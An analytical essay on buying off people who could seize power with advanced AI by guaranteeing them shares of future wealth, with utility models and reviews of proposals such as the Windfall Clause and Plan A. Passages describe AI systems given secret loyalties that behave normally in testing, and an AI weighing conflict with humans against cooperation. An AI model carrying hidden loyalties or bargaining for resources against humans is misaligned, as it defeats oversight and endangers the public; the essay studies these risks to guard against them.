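# Buying off selfish power-holders with guaranteed shares of abundance

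## The offer and the people it is meant for

A buy-off offer guarantees a benefit to a power-holder who agrees to give up control, share it, or not seize it. A power-holder here is a person or small group that controls advanced AI, or could use it to take over a state or the world. The proposal is part of the debate about who will govern once AI can do most of the work people do now, and it relies on the wealth such AI might create. If total wealth grows enormously, a share too small for anyone else to miss could still make its owner richer than anyone in history.

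In a hypothetical case, the head of an AI project has systems far ahead of any rival's. They guard the country's networks and steer a growing part of its armed forces, and the engineers who train them answer to her. She thinks she has a 70 percent chance of taking over the government if she tries, but failure would mean prison or death. Before she moves, the government and its allies offer her a settlement. She would place the systems under shared control and give up any attempt to seize power. In return, she would keep her freedom and receive a protected fortune and access to whatever medicine the new technology brings, which may greatly extend her life. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the combined wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion today. Her fortune could be a thousand times that and still be a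 small share of an economy that had spread beyond Earth.

Some writers measure the prize in galaxies. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about 4 billion galaxies among the reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a technologically mature civilization could eventually use. A one-billionth share would be about four galaxies. Nobody can hand over a galaxy today, and whether anyone could guarantee delivery later is a large part of the difficulty.

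The rest of the world might have reason to pay even someone who deserves nothing. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the future would go best if between ten thousand and a million people shared power. The estimate comes from toy models with guessed inputs, and it assumes that the people in power differ from one another as much as randomly chosen humans do, which a clique of plotters would not. Still, the models give a reason to worry most about seizures by very small groups, because a lone ruler has no equals to argue with and nobody to trade with. Paying a few trillion dollars to prevent such a seizure seems cheap compared with what would be lost.

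### How a few people could take power and keep it

Seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the government running and workers have to turn up, and any of these groups can stop a coup by refusing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report, that advanced AI could remove this check. In an AI-enabled coup, a leader would seize power by using machines to replace the people whose cooperation he used to need.

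The report singles out three dangers. A head of state or of a company could build AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally, and install them in the army and the civil service. Someone with access to the training process could instil a secret loyalty, so that the systems behave normally in testing but serve a hidden master once they control weapons. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design while nobody else has comparable ones. The plotter would not have to win over a human army or the public in any of these cases, and a general strike would have little force against an economy that no longer runs on human labour.

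Keeping power would get easier as well. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that internal protest did not bring down the most totalitarian regimes of the past. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge governments. AI surveillance could make resistance even harder, and radical life extension could mean that subjects can no longer count on such a ruler eventually dying.

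*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes a path on which every country's military eventually depends wholly on AI for protection against everyone else's AI. When Cotra wrote in June 2026, the leading AI companies were within a few months of one another in capability, which limited what any one of them could do alone. But an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the research that produces better AI, could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

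In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, which is lower mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

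These are gut estimates fed through a simple model, as nonplus acknowledges, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The ordering is more useful, and it makes the project head in the invented case a less typical recipient than a president or a party chief. The two largest routes on the list are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company. A scheme designed for technology founders would miss most of the danger. A head of government also already has many of the personal comforts that money could buy.

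Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument, made with the security researcher Bruce Schneier, that rulers will not easily escape their dependence on other people. AI does help an autocrat watch subordinates. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records across more than 150 state databases and caught 8,700 officials who appeared to be stealing public money or favouring relatives. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it watched. AI may also replace subordinates, but somebody has to build and maintain the machines, and the ruler cannot judge that person's work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who ended up selling the empire they protected. An engineer who has made a deal with a challenger could delay an alert by a few hours, and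 the ruler would not know why it was late.

Russia's government has already had to court such people. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. This was a small-scale buy-off of people who had leverage because they were hard to replace. Gunitsky's argument holds only while AI systems need human minders, and he mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects that need to end soon. Until then, a coup is riskier than its leader may suppose, which makes a safe fortune more attractive.

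### Selfish and ideological power-holders

A selfish power-holder mainly wants personal goods such as safety, comfort, long life and wealth. King Leopold II of Belgium, who ran the Congo Free State as a private possession, is a fair example; *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes the mass killing there primarily to greed. An ideological power-holder mainly wants the world arranged according to a doctrine, regardless of personal gain. Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* years before he took office, and giving him wealth and comfort would not have met any of the book's demands.

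One way to tell fanatics from selfish people is by what they will give up. Many fanatics are willing to die for their cause, while people with strongly narcissistic or psychopathic traits are generally out for themselves and need to stay alive to enjoy a fortune.

Most people have a mix of selfish and ideological motives. Leopold's rule drew on colonial racism as well as greed. Leaders of fanatical movements, including Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, almost always had the self-centred and ruthless traits expected of a purely selfish ruler. Their followers' motives vary too. The same study's rough guess is that perhaps 5 to 25 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's more than 100 million members are true believers and that most are careerists. An offer that would not appeal to a movement's founder might therefore work quite well on lower-ranking officials.

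The study's historical tally is weak evidence about the motives of people who might seize power with AI. It lists ideological fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, all except Leopold's Congo and the First World War, which looks discouraging for buying off power-holders. But a ranking by death toll favors rulers who had a reason to kill millions, and someone who merely steals a country seldom makes the list. Selfish motives could even become more common among those who seize power, since AI may allow a takeover with little bloodshed, which would tempt people who would never have led a violent revolution.

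In the discussion of *aligned ai is dual use technology*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, one participant cites a *Forbes* count that the 400 richest Americans of 2023 had given more than $250 billion to charity, less than 6 percent of their combined net worth. The participant concludes that billionaires, like most people, are mostly selfish and don't become much less selfish as they grow richer. Another participant had objected that a reasonable fraction of billionaires have committed large parts of their wealth to charity. Such commitments may take decades to show up in a count of gifts. The figure fits the selfish type reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether any of the 400 feel they have enough, which matters just as much for a buy-off offer.

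### What makes an offer work

An offer can succeed only if it contains things the recipient wants, the recipient believes it, and it is worth more to them than the gamble for full control.

Economists use the word utility for how much an outcome is worth to a person, as distinct from how much wealth it brings. For most people, each addition to their wealth adds less utility than the last, so a fortieth house improves someone's life far less than a first. If the head of the AI project is like most people in this respect, the settlement already gives her nearly as much utility as a successful coup would, without the coup's 30 percent chance of prison or death. The smallest share she ought to accept can be calculated from her odds of success and how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to her.

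Forethought calls people whose preferences level off as they gain resources "easygoers". An easygoer might want the Milky Way to be a pleasant place full of flourishing humans and care little about the rest of the universe. "Rivals" value every additional galaxy as much as the last, and want it for something that leaves no room for other people's aims. Forethought thinks it somewhat plausible that easygoers far outnumber rivals, since most people today have preferences that level off. But people may come to want more after reflecting on their values, after satisfying their simpler wishes, or once technology lets one person consume vast resources for private benefit.

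The division between easygoers and rivals differs from the division between selfish and ideological people. One of Forethought's examples of a rival is someone who values societies full of copies of themselves. That wish is extremely selfish, but no small share would satisfy it. Selfishness is therefore only a rough guide to who will settle for a small share. The good candidates are selfish people whose wants are limited.

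A commenter on *on owning galaxies*, another LessWrong post, doubts that a powerful person would be satisfied with anything less than everything. The commenter says that being a trillionaire is nothing compared to being "King of the Lightcone", where the lightcone is all the space that anyone starting from here could ever reach. This seems right about a leader who enjoys supremacy for its own sake, because nobody can give him a small, safe share of standing above everyone else. The objection is weaker for a leader who wants the things that supremacy would bring. He may well prefer the whole lightcone to a trillion dollars and still be unwilling to risk his life to get it.

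Recipients weigh the offer against their own estimate of their odds of seizing power, which may be wrong. Overconfidence is a common cause of wars that the losing side should never have started, such as the one Japan began by attacking Pearl Harbor. A plotter who thinks his chance of success is 99 percent when it is really 50 will turn down a settlement that would have served him well. Good information about how coups fail, including through late alerts from disloyal engineers, could then do more to persuade him than a larger payment.

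Even a generous offer to a realistic person can fail if the two sides don't trust each other. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal breaks down because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break its promise. This seems to be part of why Finland and the Soviet Union went to war in 1939. The Finns could not trust that the Soviets would stop at the territory they asked for. The head of the AI project is in the Finns' position, because her bargaining power is her control of the systems, and the settlement requires her to hand that over. A later government could confiscate her fortune and put her on trial, and no court could make a state with the strongest AI keep its promise. Dictators considering a comfortable exile have faced the same risk. The government also has reason to distrust her, since she could take the money and hand over systems that are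 still secretly loyal to her.

What is offered also has to suit the person. Wealth and long life suit Leopold, but they are almost worthless to someone who wants the world to follow a doctrine. Some believers hold their cause as a sacred value, which they refuse to trade for money at all.

The plotter can also offer shares. According to the same comment on *on owning galaxies*, a leader might have to grant stakes to other parties, but not to very many. An engineer whose cooperation decides the outcome might then have two offers, one from the government and one from the head of the project. The second could well be larger, but it is harder to believe, because after a successful coup the engineer's share would last only as long as the new ruler needed engineers.

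## How small a share a selfish power-holder should accept

The head of the AI project can take the settlement, or she can try to seize everything, which she expects to work 70 percent of the time. Her reservation share is the smallest guaranteed share that she would prefer to making the attempt. To calculate it, let 1 stand for all the reachable resources, and let u(x) be the utility she would get from owning a fraction x of them. Let p be her chance of success and f the fraction she would have left after failing. She should accept a guaranteed share s if

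u(s) ≥ p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(f)

The left side is the value of the settlement to her. The right side is the value of the gamble, which is the sum of the utilities of winning and losing, each weighted by its probability.

Carl Shulman (2010) made an early form of this comparison for AI systems in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, which asked when a powerful AI system that is indifferent to humans would start a conflict with them. He argued that this depends mainly on how much the system can expect from cooperating, compared with successful and failed aggression. A system with only a moderate chance of winning therefore has less reason to fight. Shulman suggested building AI systems that people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that would narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. A buy-off offer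 tries to narrow the same gap for a human power-holder, whose appetites nobody can design.

Neither side needs goodwill for such a deal to work. In the model from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agents trade only as long as trade brings them more than taking the same resources by force.

### Satiable, logarithmic and linear preferences

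How small s can be depends on how quickly extra resources stop mattering to her. Suppose that her preferences are satiable, which means that a small part of the reachable resources would almost fully meet them. A simple curve with this property is u(x) = x/(x + k). Her utility is zero if she owns nothing and one half if she owns the fraction k, and it then creeps up towards 1. Let k be one ten-billionth, written 10⁻¹⁰, and let failure be worth nothing to her. Owning everything is then worth almost exactly 1, and the smallest acceptable share is

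s = k·p/(1 − p)

With a 90 percent chance of success, her odds of winning are nine to one, so she wants at least nine times k, or about one billionth of everything. At 99 percent she wants at least 99 times k, about one hundred-millionth. At the 70 percent she expects, she wants at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is slightly less than one galaxy if 4 billion are reachable.

If her utility is logarithmic, u(x) = ln x, every doubling of her resources adds the same amount of utility. This is also a case of diminishing returns, since going from one galaxy to two is worth as much to her as going from a billion to two billion. We have to assume that failure leaves her with something, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and she would otherwise refuse any gamble with the slightest risk. If failure leaves her with a fraction f of the total, the condition reduces to s = f^(1 − p). Suppose f is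 10⁻²⁰, which is one star if there are 10²⁰ of them. She then wants 1 percent of everything if her chance of success is 90 percent, and 63 percent if it is 99 percent.

The number of doublings explains the jump. Getting from 10⁻²⁰ to the whole takes about 66 of them. A 10 percent risk of losing them all means losing 6.6 doublings on average, so she will accept a share 6.6 halvings below the whole, or about 1 percent. A 1 percent risk means losing only two-thirds of a doubling on average, so she will give up much less to avoid it.

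A power-holder with linear preferences, for whom twice the resources are always twice as good, should not accept less than the expected share from trying to take everything. If failure is worth nothing, the smallest acceptable share s equals p, the probability of success.

| Chance of success | Satiable | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% |
| 70% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 70% |
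| 90% | about 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 90% |
| 99% | about 10⁻⁸ | 63% | 99% |
| 99.9% | about 10⁻⁷ | 95% | 99.9% |

Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to make a selfish power-holder accept a small share when she is nearly certain to win. With logarithmic utility, her returns diminish steeply, but she still demands most of the universe if her chance of winning is 99 percent. At such odds, she would accept a small share only if her utility has a ceiling and a tiny share brings her close to it.

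Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making AI systems safer by training them to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that they would, for example, take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system had an even chance of taking over, people could win its cooperation with much less than half the universe. This example depends heavily on the even odds. At even odds, the logarithmic and satiable power-holders would accept the same share (the exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen), but the shares they require diverge very fast as p rises.

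Even a satiable person would demand a lot if she were confident enough of success. If she had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, she would want a ten-thousandth of everything, or 400,000 galaxies. Hardly any plotter could have good grounds for such confidence, but rulers do misjudge their chances, and what they would accept depends on the chances they believe they have.

### Raising and lowering the price

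The smallest share the project head would accept also depends on how failed plotters are treated. If she had a 90 percent chance of success and satiable preferences, expecting a life after failure half as good as owning everything would roughly double the share she required. If she had the same chance but logarithmic preferences, keeping 10⁻¹⁰ of everything after failing instead of 10⁻²⁰ would raise that share from 1 percent to 10 percent. Leniency towards people whose coups fail may have other merits, but it increases the share needed to settle with people who haven't yet tried.

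So far we have assumed that the promise will be kept. Suppose instead that she thinks the other side will keep it with probability r, and that a broken promise would leave her as badly off as a failed coup. For the satiable power-holder, the left side of the condition is then r·u(s). Since u(s) can never exceed 1, no share is large enough if r is clearly below p. A plotter with a 90 percent chance of winning and 80 percent confidence in the promise should turn down the offer, whether it is one galaxy or a million. Past a certain point, the other side can improve its offer only by making it more believable.

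An early offer can be much smaller than a late one. If ten contenders are evenly matched and one of them is bound to end up with everything, each has a 10 percent chance. A satiable contender would settle for about 10⁻¹¹ of the total, a logarithmic one for about 10⁻¹⁸, and a linear one for a tenth. An equal split would therefore give each of them at least the share they would accept. Once one contender has pulled far ahead, a logarithmic leader may want most of the total and a linear leader nearly all of it.

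Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, make a related case for agreeing in advance. Nobody knows who will build superintelligent AI, or when or where. Most actors also benefit less from each addition to their wealth, so they would generally gain from a kind of insurance scheme that redistributed some of the winnings. That argument weakens as the uncertainty shrinks. The president of a country with a clear lead in AI has less use for insurance than the head of one of several close competitors, and is also more likely to seize power.

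### How much a tiny share would hold

Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are reachable, assuming that no other civilisation is in the way and that self-copying probes can cross between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light. A one-billionth share would contain between a billion and a hundred billion stars. Most of this wealth would take a very long time to reach and use, so someone who expects to die at 90 has little reason to want it. A person who expects new medicine to keep her alive indefinitely might be willing to wait.

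Their other example doesn't require space travel. Suppose the world economy grew until 5 percent of its output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. Annual output would have to double about six times from its 2017 level, to about $6 quadrillion. This is 50 to 75 times the 2017 figure, depending on how one compares prices between countries.

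If 5 percent of such an economy could support the whole human population in comfort, one person's luxury would take a very small share. A satiable plotter might be half satisfied with $100 million a year and have a 90 percent chance of success. By the same formula, she should accept a guaranteed $900 million a year. That is about 0.001 percent of world output in 2017, and 0.000015 percent of the $6 quadrillion economy. A satiable person should accept a fixed quantity of goods, which becomes a smaller share of output as the economy grows.

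So the world could already afford to pay her. Growth matters more because it would let the world pay more such people at once and would expand what money can buy, since no amount of it can buy a plotter an extra century of life today. Growth does very little to reduce the share that the other types would demand. If total resources grew 75-fold and failure still left her with the same absolute amount, the logarithmic power-holder with a 99 percent chance of success would lower her demand from 63 percent to about 60 percent, and the linear one wouldn't lower hers at all.

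Bostrom and colleagues think that most people have fairly steep diminishing returns in power too. They argue that most people would much rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. The expected number of lives is the same in both cases, so this preference is a sign of diminishing returns. The argument is plausible for most people but weaker for presidents and party chiefs, who have spent decades competing for control over other people's lives, and some of whom may want power for its own sake.

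### Paying many people at once

A coup can depend on many people, so a settlement might have to include generals, officials, engineers and investors as well as the leader. Someone with satiable preferences should accept 10⁻⁸ of everything instead of attempting a coup with a 99 percent chance of success. If a million people each wanted that share, together they would receive 1 percent of everything. A clique of 25 would receive about a thousand galaxies out of 4 billion.

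Having to divide the winnings among a coalition barely lowers the guaranteed share that each satiable member would want. In a coalition of a million, a member who received a millionth of everything after a successful coup would already be 99.99 percent satisfied, so each would still want nearly 10⁻⁸. With logarithmic preferences and the same 99 percent chance of success, the million members would together want 72 percent of the total, compared with 63 percent for a lone plotter. With linear preferences, a coalition of any size would want 99 percent.

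Satiable preferences also make it possible for rivals to settle when they disagree about who is winning. Suppose two rival project heads each believe they have a 90 percent chance of taking over. At least one of them is badly wrong. If both have linear preferences, their demands add up to 180 percent of everything, so no settlement can satisfy them. If both are satiable, they want only about two billionths between them, and they can settle without working out who is mistaken.

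Not everyone could be given a share of 10⁻⁸, because ten billion such shares would require a hundred times the resources that exist. But very few people have any real chance of seizing the world, and the rest do not need shares that large. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a suggestion that the philosopher William MacAskill made in 2018 to divide the universe into ten-billionths, give one to each person, and let people trade from there. He has since become less optimistic about such schemes. A ten-billionth is also the value of k used here, so on this curve an equal share would leave each person half satisfied. That would be enough to buy off a satiable plotter only if their chance of success was no better than even.

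### Who would use the distant galaxies

It makes sense for the rest of the world to be generous with galaxies only if it has some use for the ones it keeps and the recipients don't want those too. Forethought's toy model of this includes the satiable "easygoers", the linear "rivals", and a third type called "bodhisattvas", after the Buddhist term for someone who works to free all beings from suffering. The bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as they can with diverse societies of flourishing beings, so they want unlimited space, as the rivals do.

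In the model, an auction of space resources follows the intelligence explosion. The easygoers bid up prices in the Milky Way and its neighbourhood and ignore everything further out. Distant galaxies therefore stay cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal budgets on average, the bodhisattvas get B/(R + B) of these galaxies. Forethought treats this fraction as the share of the future's possible value that people achieve. The number of easygoers doesn't appear in the formula because their wants take up so little of the total.

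Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A million power-holders would include about a hundred of each, and the bodhisattvas would get about half of the distant galaxies. A lone ruler would almost certainly be an easygoer, who would look after the Milky Way and make little use of the other 4 billion galaxies. On these assumptions, the expected value of rule by one person is only about 1/10,000 of what was possible. This is a strong reason to buy off an easygoer, since the settlement gives him nearly everything he would have used and frees the rest for others.

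These results depend on guesses about how common each type is. Forethought puts the share of bodhisattvas anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. If more than a tenth of power-holders were rivals, a few bodhisattvas would get very little. The model also assumes that everyone abides by the auction, which a rival with a much stronger army has no obvious reason to do.

The auction also raises a practical problem, because easygoers don't want the cheap galaxies. An egoist may put no value on a galaxy that no ship will reach for millions of years. An offer to such a person would have to consist of things nearby, such as land on Earth, computing power, medical care or stars in the Milky Way. There should still be enough for everyone. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, which would be 100,000 for each of a million claimants. Competition for Earth would be fiercer, and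 a settlement that promised the same coastline to several people would fail no matter how many galaxies it also offered.

### Whether selfish wants stay small

All of the results in which a small share is enough assume that selfish people's wants have a ceiling. David Althaus and his co-authors guess in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that most people, judging selfishly, would be quite happy with only a galaxy or two, and that some frugal people might make do with a single solar system. They expect moral desires to be harder to satisfy, and cite Shulman's 2010 paper in support. Most egoists don't care about an unsettled galaxy far away, whereas a classical utilitarian, who wants to maximize total happiness, would regard leaving it empty as an enormous waste.

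The guess about a galaxy or two fits the satiable curve well. With k at 10⁻¹⁰, one galaxy gives a person 71 percent of the satisfaction of owning everything, and two galaxies give 83 percent. One galaxy would therefore be just enough for the project head, who has a 70 percent chance of success. But it is only a guess, since nobody has ever owned that much.

The wish for a long life, at least, seems easy to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support something like 10³⁵ biological human lives. One billionth of those stars could then support 10²⁶ lives, far more than one person could live through before the last stars burned out.

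In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are less sure that selfish wants stay small. They begin with the hopeful argument that people who became rich enough would spend almost everything extra on altruism, because their selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner than their altruistic ones. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with a government planner who cares mainly about cheap meat and very slightly about animals. The planner permits factory farming while the country is poor, but will eventually outlaw it if the country becomes rich enough.

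MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the mechanism but point out that it favours whichever desire is slowest to be satisfied as resources grow, which may be a selfish one. Someone might think 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as good as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or build more and more shrines to themselves that they know benefit nobody.

Their figures on giving support the same conclusion as the *Forbes* count of the 400 richest Americans. The world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return. But keeping his shares doesn't show that a billionaire would risk them, and his freedom, for a chance to own a thousand times more.

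What people would spend their resources on can also differ from what they would gamble for. Imagine a power-holder whose utility is 99 percent satiable, on the same curve as before, and 1 percent linear, because she likes collecting galaxies. If she owned everything, she would spend 99.99 percent of it on the collection, since her other wants would be almost satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse would be right about her. But with a 90 percent chance of taking over, she would still settle for about a billionth of the total, because the collection accounts for only 1 percent of the utility at stake and she would lose the other 99 percent too if the coup failed. Even with a 98 percent chance, she would accept about a hundred-millionth, but at 99.5 percent she would demand half of everything, and at 99.9 percent nine-tenths.

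So a weak but unlimited want does little harm as long as its weight in her utility is smaller than her chance of failing. Both sides of the dispute could be right, because a galaxy or two might satisfy most egoists who still have something to fear, but not the same people once they were practically certain to win. But someone who cares mainly about the copies or the shrines has effectively linear utility, and would want a share close to p from the start.

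MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention positional goods, which are valuable because other people have less of them. Their example is someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has. Althaus concedes that such zero-sum contests for status could become more common as scarcity recedes. Satisfying one person who wants the biggest collection takes fairly few resources, provided that everyone else's is small. But two people can't both have the biggest collection, however much wealth there is, and each galaxy added to one person's share makes the other's worth less.

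## What existing proposals would give, and on what conditions

The settlement offered to the head of the AI project pays a dangerous person to stand down. Most published proposals for sharing the wealth of advanced AI instead ask whoever ends up in control to promise in advance to be generous to everyone else. The project head can bargain because she could attempt a coup, but people who hope for a winner's generosity may have no way to hurt him, so he can give them as much or as little as he likes. Some agreements between states combine these approaches, with the leading country promising its rivals a share of the proceeds in return for an end to their racing.

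### Why a larger total favours sharing

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, fighting over them would look silly, because cooperation would be a safer way to become much better off. He calls such a future "Paretotopian", after the Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Nobody is paid to cooperate in this proposal, and each side refrains from fighting because it expects to do very well anyway.

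His 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers two rivals dividing a growing total. To illustrate how much growth could weaken the incentive to grab, suppose that each rival owns half of what exists today, has utility logarithmic in its holdings, and would be left with only its present holdings if a grab failed. If the total is about to grow by half, an equal split multiplies a rival's holdings by 1.5, and seizing 90 percent of the new total multiplies them by 2.7. The grab is worth trying if its chance of success is above 41 percent. If the total is about to grow a thousandfold, the equal split multiplies holdings by 1,000 and the grab multiplies them by 1,800, so the grab is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 92 percent.

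If utility is logarithmic in wealth, going from half to nine-tenths of the total adds the same utility in a rich world as in a poor one. Grabbing for more is a worse bet in the rich world because failure forfeits so much more. Drexler adds a psychological reason, that people judge gains against what they have now. Someone with $100,000 a year would be far keener to get $200,000 than to get $200 million instead of $100 million.

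Like the logarithmic offers in the previous section, the argument fails when a rival is almost certain to win. It also depends on both sides understanding the economic prospects in advance, because governments that expect the economy to keep growing at about 3.5 percent a year have the same incentives as in the poorer world.

Drexler concedes that wealth does little for people who value power over others. He also maintains that one party's resources need not threaten another's security, but leaves the full argument for elsewhere. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, gives a reason to doubt this second claim. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of that energy could outgrow and dominate the others without using military force. The size of each country's share might therefore matter a great deal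 inside the solar system, even if everyone is rich.

### Promises from the likely winner

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known proposal of this kind. An AI company would commit to giving away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example if they exceeded 1 percent of world economic output. A company that thinks such a windfall unlikely gives up very little by signing early.

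No leading AI company had signed such a clause by the end of 2025. OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, before there was any windfall to share, and the nonprofit took an ordinary stake of about a quarter of the company. Neither arrangement would have restrained a chief executive planning a coup, because the coup would soon give them control of the courts that enforce such contracts.

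Even a very small guaranteed share could be worth a lot. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the step from giving nothing to giving 0.1 percent may matter most. On their estimate of the reachable stars, 0.1 percent divided among 8 billion people would come to more than 100,000 stars each. Raising the share to 10 percent would give each person a hundred times as many, but people mostly couldn't use the first 100,000. It therefore seems better to make a small share nearly certain than to bargain for a larger one. This argument is weaker for wealth on Earth, because 0.1 percent of output in the $6 quadrillion economy described earlier would be only about $750 a year for each person.

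A winner might be generous without having promised anything. According to an optimistic argument from 2026, competition for power corrupts people, while secure power would tend to improve them. Past rulers were often cruel because they feared rivals, needed their subjects' labour or believed false reports. In the Soviet "Ryazan miracle", a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A sole ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no need for anyone's labour and accurate advice. Making his subjects rich would cost him almost nothing, and he would have centuries to reconsider his values. On this view, the chance of a good outcome is 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a truly horrible one is 1 to 10 percent.

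The argument is right that poverty and fear explain much past cruelty, including Leopold's rubber trade. But a sole ruler would first have to win the competition that supposedly makes people worse. Once secure, he could tell his AI adviser to soften its criticism, or refuse to hear any. He might want adulation or obedience, which would still appeal to him when food and houses are free. He might also make an honest mistake, such as failing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer, and nobody could make him correct it. No one has ever held this kind of power, so the percentages are guesses about how human nature would respond to it. Even if they are right, a 1 to 10 percent risk is enormous when the losers have no way out.

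### Bargains between states

MacAskill describes a bargain in which the United States would promise to respect China's sovereignty and give it a share of power and benefits after superintelligence, if China let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone. China's leaders would get a fairly good outcome for certain and would no longer risk an American victory that ended Communist Party rule. For the United States, Forethought says, 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it, but this is true only if returns diminish. Both sides have to settle before the race is decided, while China still has something to give up.

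Promises to foreign countries could also make a coup at home less likely, because a government that doesn't fear losing a race has less reason to rush everything into one secret project that a small group could capture. Sharing money with citizens gives much less protection, because whoever controls the machines can stop the payments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI scenarios discussed below, warns in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that governments may lose interest in citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Sharing control is harder to reverse than sharing money. MacAskill wants several companies to supply military AI and several branches of government to oversee it. He also notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain, which gives them considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion.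 These countries would need to use that power during this early period.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains the most detailed agreement. It recommends Plan A, which it presents as a story that runs to 2040. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until that year, make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country gives up its chance of outright victory in return for the other doing the same, so China, which is behind, gains an enforced tie.

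Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) proposes that other countries follow the plan's rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. It describes this as "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since these countries could do little with AI on their own. They would therefore be relying on a winner's generosity, even though the plan calls them participants. Within the United States, a citizen's dividend would rise from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

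Plan A also lets leaders keep their offices. Around 2040, AI systems that everyone has good reason to trust get the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power, while the American president and China's leader still run day-to-day policy. A head of government who enjoys his position may value this more than a fortune, because he gives up only the ability to become an absolute ruler. Plan A puts the chance of such an agreement at 5 to 20 percent.

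### Dividing deep space

States may divide new territory long before they know what is in it. *Carving up the future* notes that within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. The people of the Americas took no part in the negotiations.

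Plan A covers space in an epilogue because its authors feared that including it in the main story would put off policymakers in Washington. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the epilogue gives people claims on distant resources, which they can sell for assets on Earth. A tenth of the resources goes to people who have behaved altruistically. The authors also raise the possibility of handing out 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century and another 10 percent in a millennium.

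The essay mainly objects that rich people would buy up other people's galaxies, making one decade's distribution of wealth permanent. It compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners within ten years. It proposes shares that nobody can sell, pledge as collateral or lease for a thousand years. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Whether there would be probably depends on how badly people need money, since few would have to sell in a country that pays everyone a large dividend.

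MacAskill prefers to postpone most of these decisions. A treaty could forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He also wants major new laws to expire unless lawmakers renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements in the 1960s, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

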